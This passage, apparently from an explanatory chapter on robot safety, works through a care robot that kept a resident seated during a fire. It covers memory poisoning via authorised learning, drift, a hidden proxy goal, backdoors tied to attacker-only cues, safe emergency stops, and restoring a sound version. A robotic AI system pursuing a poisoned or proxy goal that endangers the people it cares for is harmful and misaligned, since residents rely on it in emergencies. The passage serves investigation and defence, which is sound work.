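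In this case, the robot took in poisoned experience through authorised learning. Every signature was valid and the start-up check passed, because the tampering happened before the maker created and signed the new version. Li and colleagues list unsafe policy updates among the consequences of memory poisoning, so a planted memory could also change the weights this way.

A careless operator could have entered the same false labels, and examining the model would not reveal whether they were entered deliberately. Investigators would need access records and interviews to establish that. They would also want to know whether the account that entered the labels had changed any others.

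Without the six evacuations, the alarm tests might eventually have produced a similar result. If a robot hears an alarm every week and there is never a fire, it has good reason to treat alarms as unimportant. That change would be drift, and it would probably appear gradually.

Two small changes can also combine, even if neither would have caused the behaviour alone. Let q be the robot's estimate of the probability that the fire is real. Suppose leading the resident out has a penalty of 20 for the disturbance, while staying put has a penalty of

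λ × q × 100

where λ is the weight on harm and 100 is the injury expected in a real fire. At first λ is 1 and q is 0.5. Staying has a penalty of 50, so the robot leads the resident out. Later, λ drifts to 0.6 and poorer recognition of smoke lowers q to 0.3. Staying now has a penalty of 18, and the robot stays.

Correcting the label restores q to 0.5 and raises the penalty to 30, so the robot leads the resident out again. An investigator who stopped there would blame recognition alone. But restoring λ while leaving q at 0.3 also raises the penalty to 30, so both changes were necessary for the failure. If the maker repaired only the recognition, the robot would have a smaller safety margin than it had at delivery.

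A wrong goal can also stay hidden until something else changes. The robot might have learned in its original training to keep the resident seated, while a written instruction to evacuate overrode this whenever an alarm sounded. If later experience made the planner stop following the instruction, version 0 would still behave well in the replays, which would suggest drift. Testing version 0 without the instruction would show that it already had the proxy goal.

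### Stopping a robot that may fall

On the night of the fire, the nurse has to stop the robot before anyone investigates. Cutting its power could make matters worse, because a two-legged humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance.

A rough calculation shows the danger. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall with a mass of 60 kilograms tips over, it releases about

60 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 500 joules

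where 9.81 is the acceleration due to gravity and 0.85 metres is the height of its centre of mass. Its head reaches the floor at about 7 metres per second, the speed of an object dropped from 2.5 metres. A real robot's knees might fold, which would change the fall, but a robot leaning over an armchair could land on the resident.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows for a more careful stop. It requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and the stop may trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary. The care robot could release its grip, step back from the resident, lower itself into a stable crouch and only then switch off its motors. If the resident were leaning on its arm, the robot would have to keep supporting them until the nurse took over.

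The Regulation also allows an operational stop, in which the motors keep their power and the machine monitors that it stays still. That could suit a robot that has no room to crouch. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine. Otherwise, a robot could go straight back to holding the resident in the chair. Separate provisions require that a loss of power not lead to a hazardous situation and that the machine be stable enough not to fall over while in use. A two-legged robot would probably need a backup power supply or a mechanical support to meet them.

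A controlled crouch depends on software, which an attacker may have altered. The balance and stopping functions should therefore run on a separate computer that uses fixed programs and that the planner and policy can't change. If that computer is also compromised, cutting the power may be the least bad option once people are clear of the robot. A wheeled base that is stable without power avoids much of this problem.

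There is no finished international standard for balancing robots. In June 2026, ISO's page *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed the proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft open for consultation. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The standards director of A3, an American automation trade association, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

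Even when finished, the standard won't cover the care home. It applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for robots elsewhere. Another project, ISO 25874, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, but it was still a working draft in January 2026, according to *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a page from DPS, Albania's standards body.

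### Isolating the robot and restoring a sound version

Once the resident is safe, staff should disconnect the robot from every network. This blocks any attacker sending it commands and keeps the night's experience out of the fleet's training data. Before anyone restarts the robot, engineers should copy its working memory, because a restart can erase the only evidence that somebody altered the weights after start-up. The Machinery Regulation lets some circuits stay connected after the main power is off, for example to protect information, so a maker could design the robot to keep its memory powered while its motors are off.

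The maker should also halt learning and updates across the fleet until it knows which robots are affected. Any robot that received version 213 or later may hold people in their chairs during a fire. The operators of these robots need to know immediately, and the robots should stop working alone with residents. Urgent security fixes should have a separate channel so that the halt doesn't leave a known flaw unpatched.

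Restoring the previous night's version would not help in the example, because it has the same fault. The maker needs to restore version 212 or an earlier one, together with its memories, instructions and success signal. A version should count as "known to be sound" only if it passes the full set of protective scenes, including the new fire scene. If tampering is possible, the version should also date from before the attacker could have gained access, because tests can miss a backdoor triggered by a cue that only the attacker knows.

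Going back to an old version has its own risks. Many secure devices reject old software even if it has a valid signature, because attackers could otherwise reinstall versions with known flaws. The maker may have to release the old weights under a new version number and signature, along with the current security fixes. The robot would also lose 188 nights of learning. If the resident has started using a wheelchair since the old version was saved, that version may be worse at recognising them.

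The maker also has to remove the false labels, or the next update could teach the robot the same behaviour again. It could then retrain version 212 on the reliable experience from the later nights and test the result as a new version.

The remedy depends on the cause. If an attacker took over the control software, the maker has to reinstall it and replace any stolen keys, since restoring the weights alone would leave the attacker in control. If the robot misread the smoke, it may be able to keep fetching water while engineers improve its recognition and staff take charge of evacuations. If the original training produced the wrong goal, the archive contains no sound version to restore. The robot would have to stop working alone with residents until the maker had retrained it on scenes in which staying seated is wrong.
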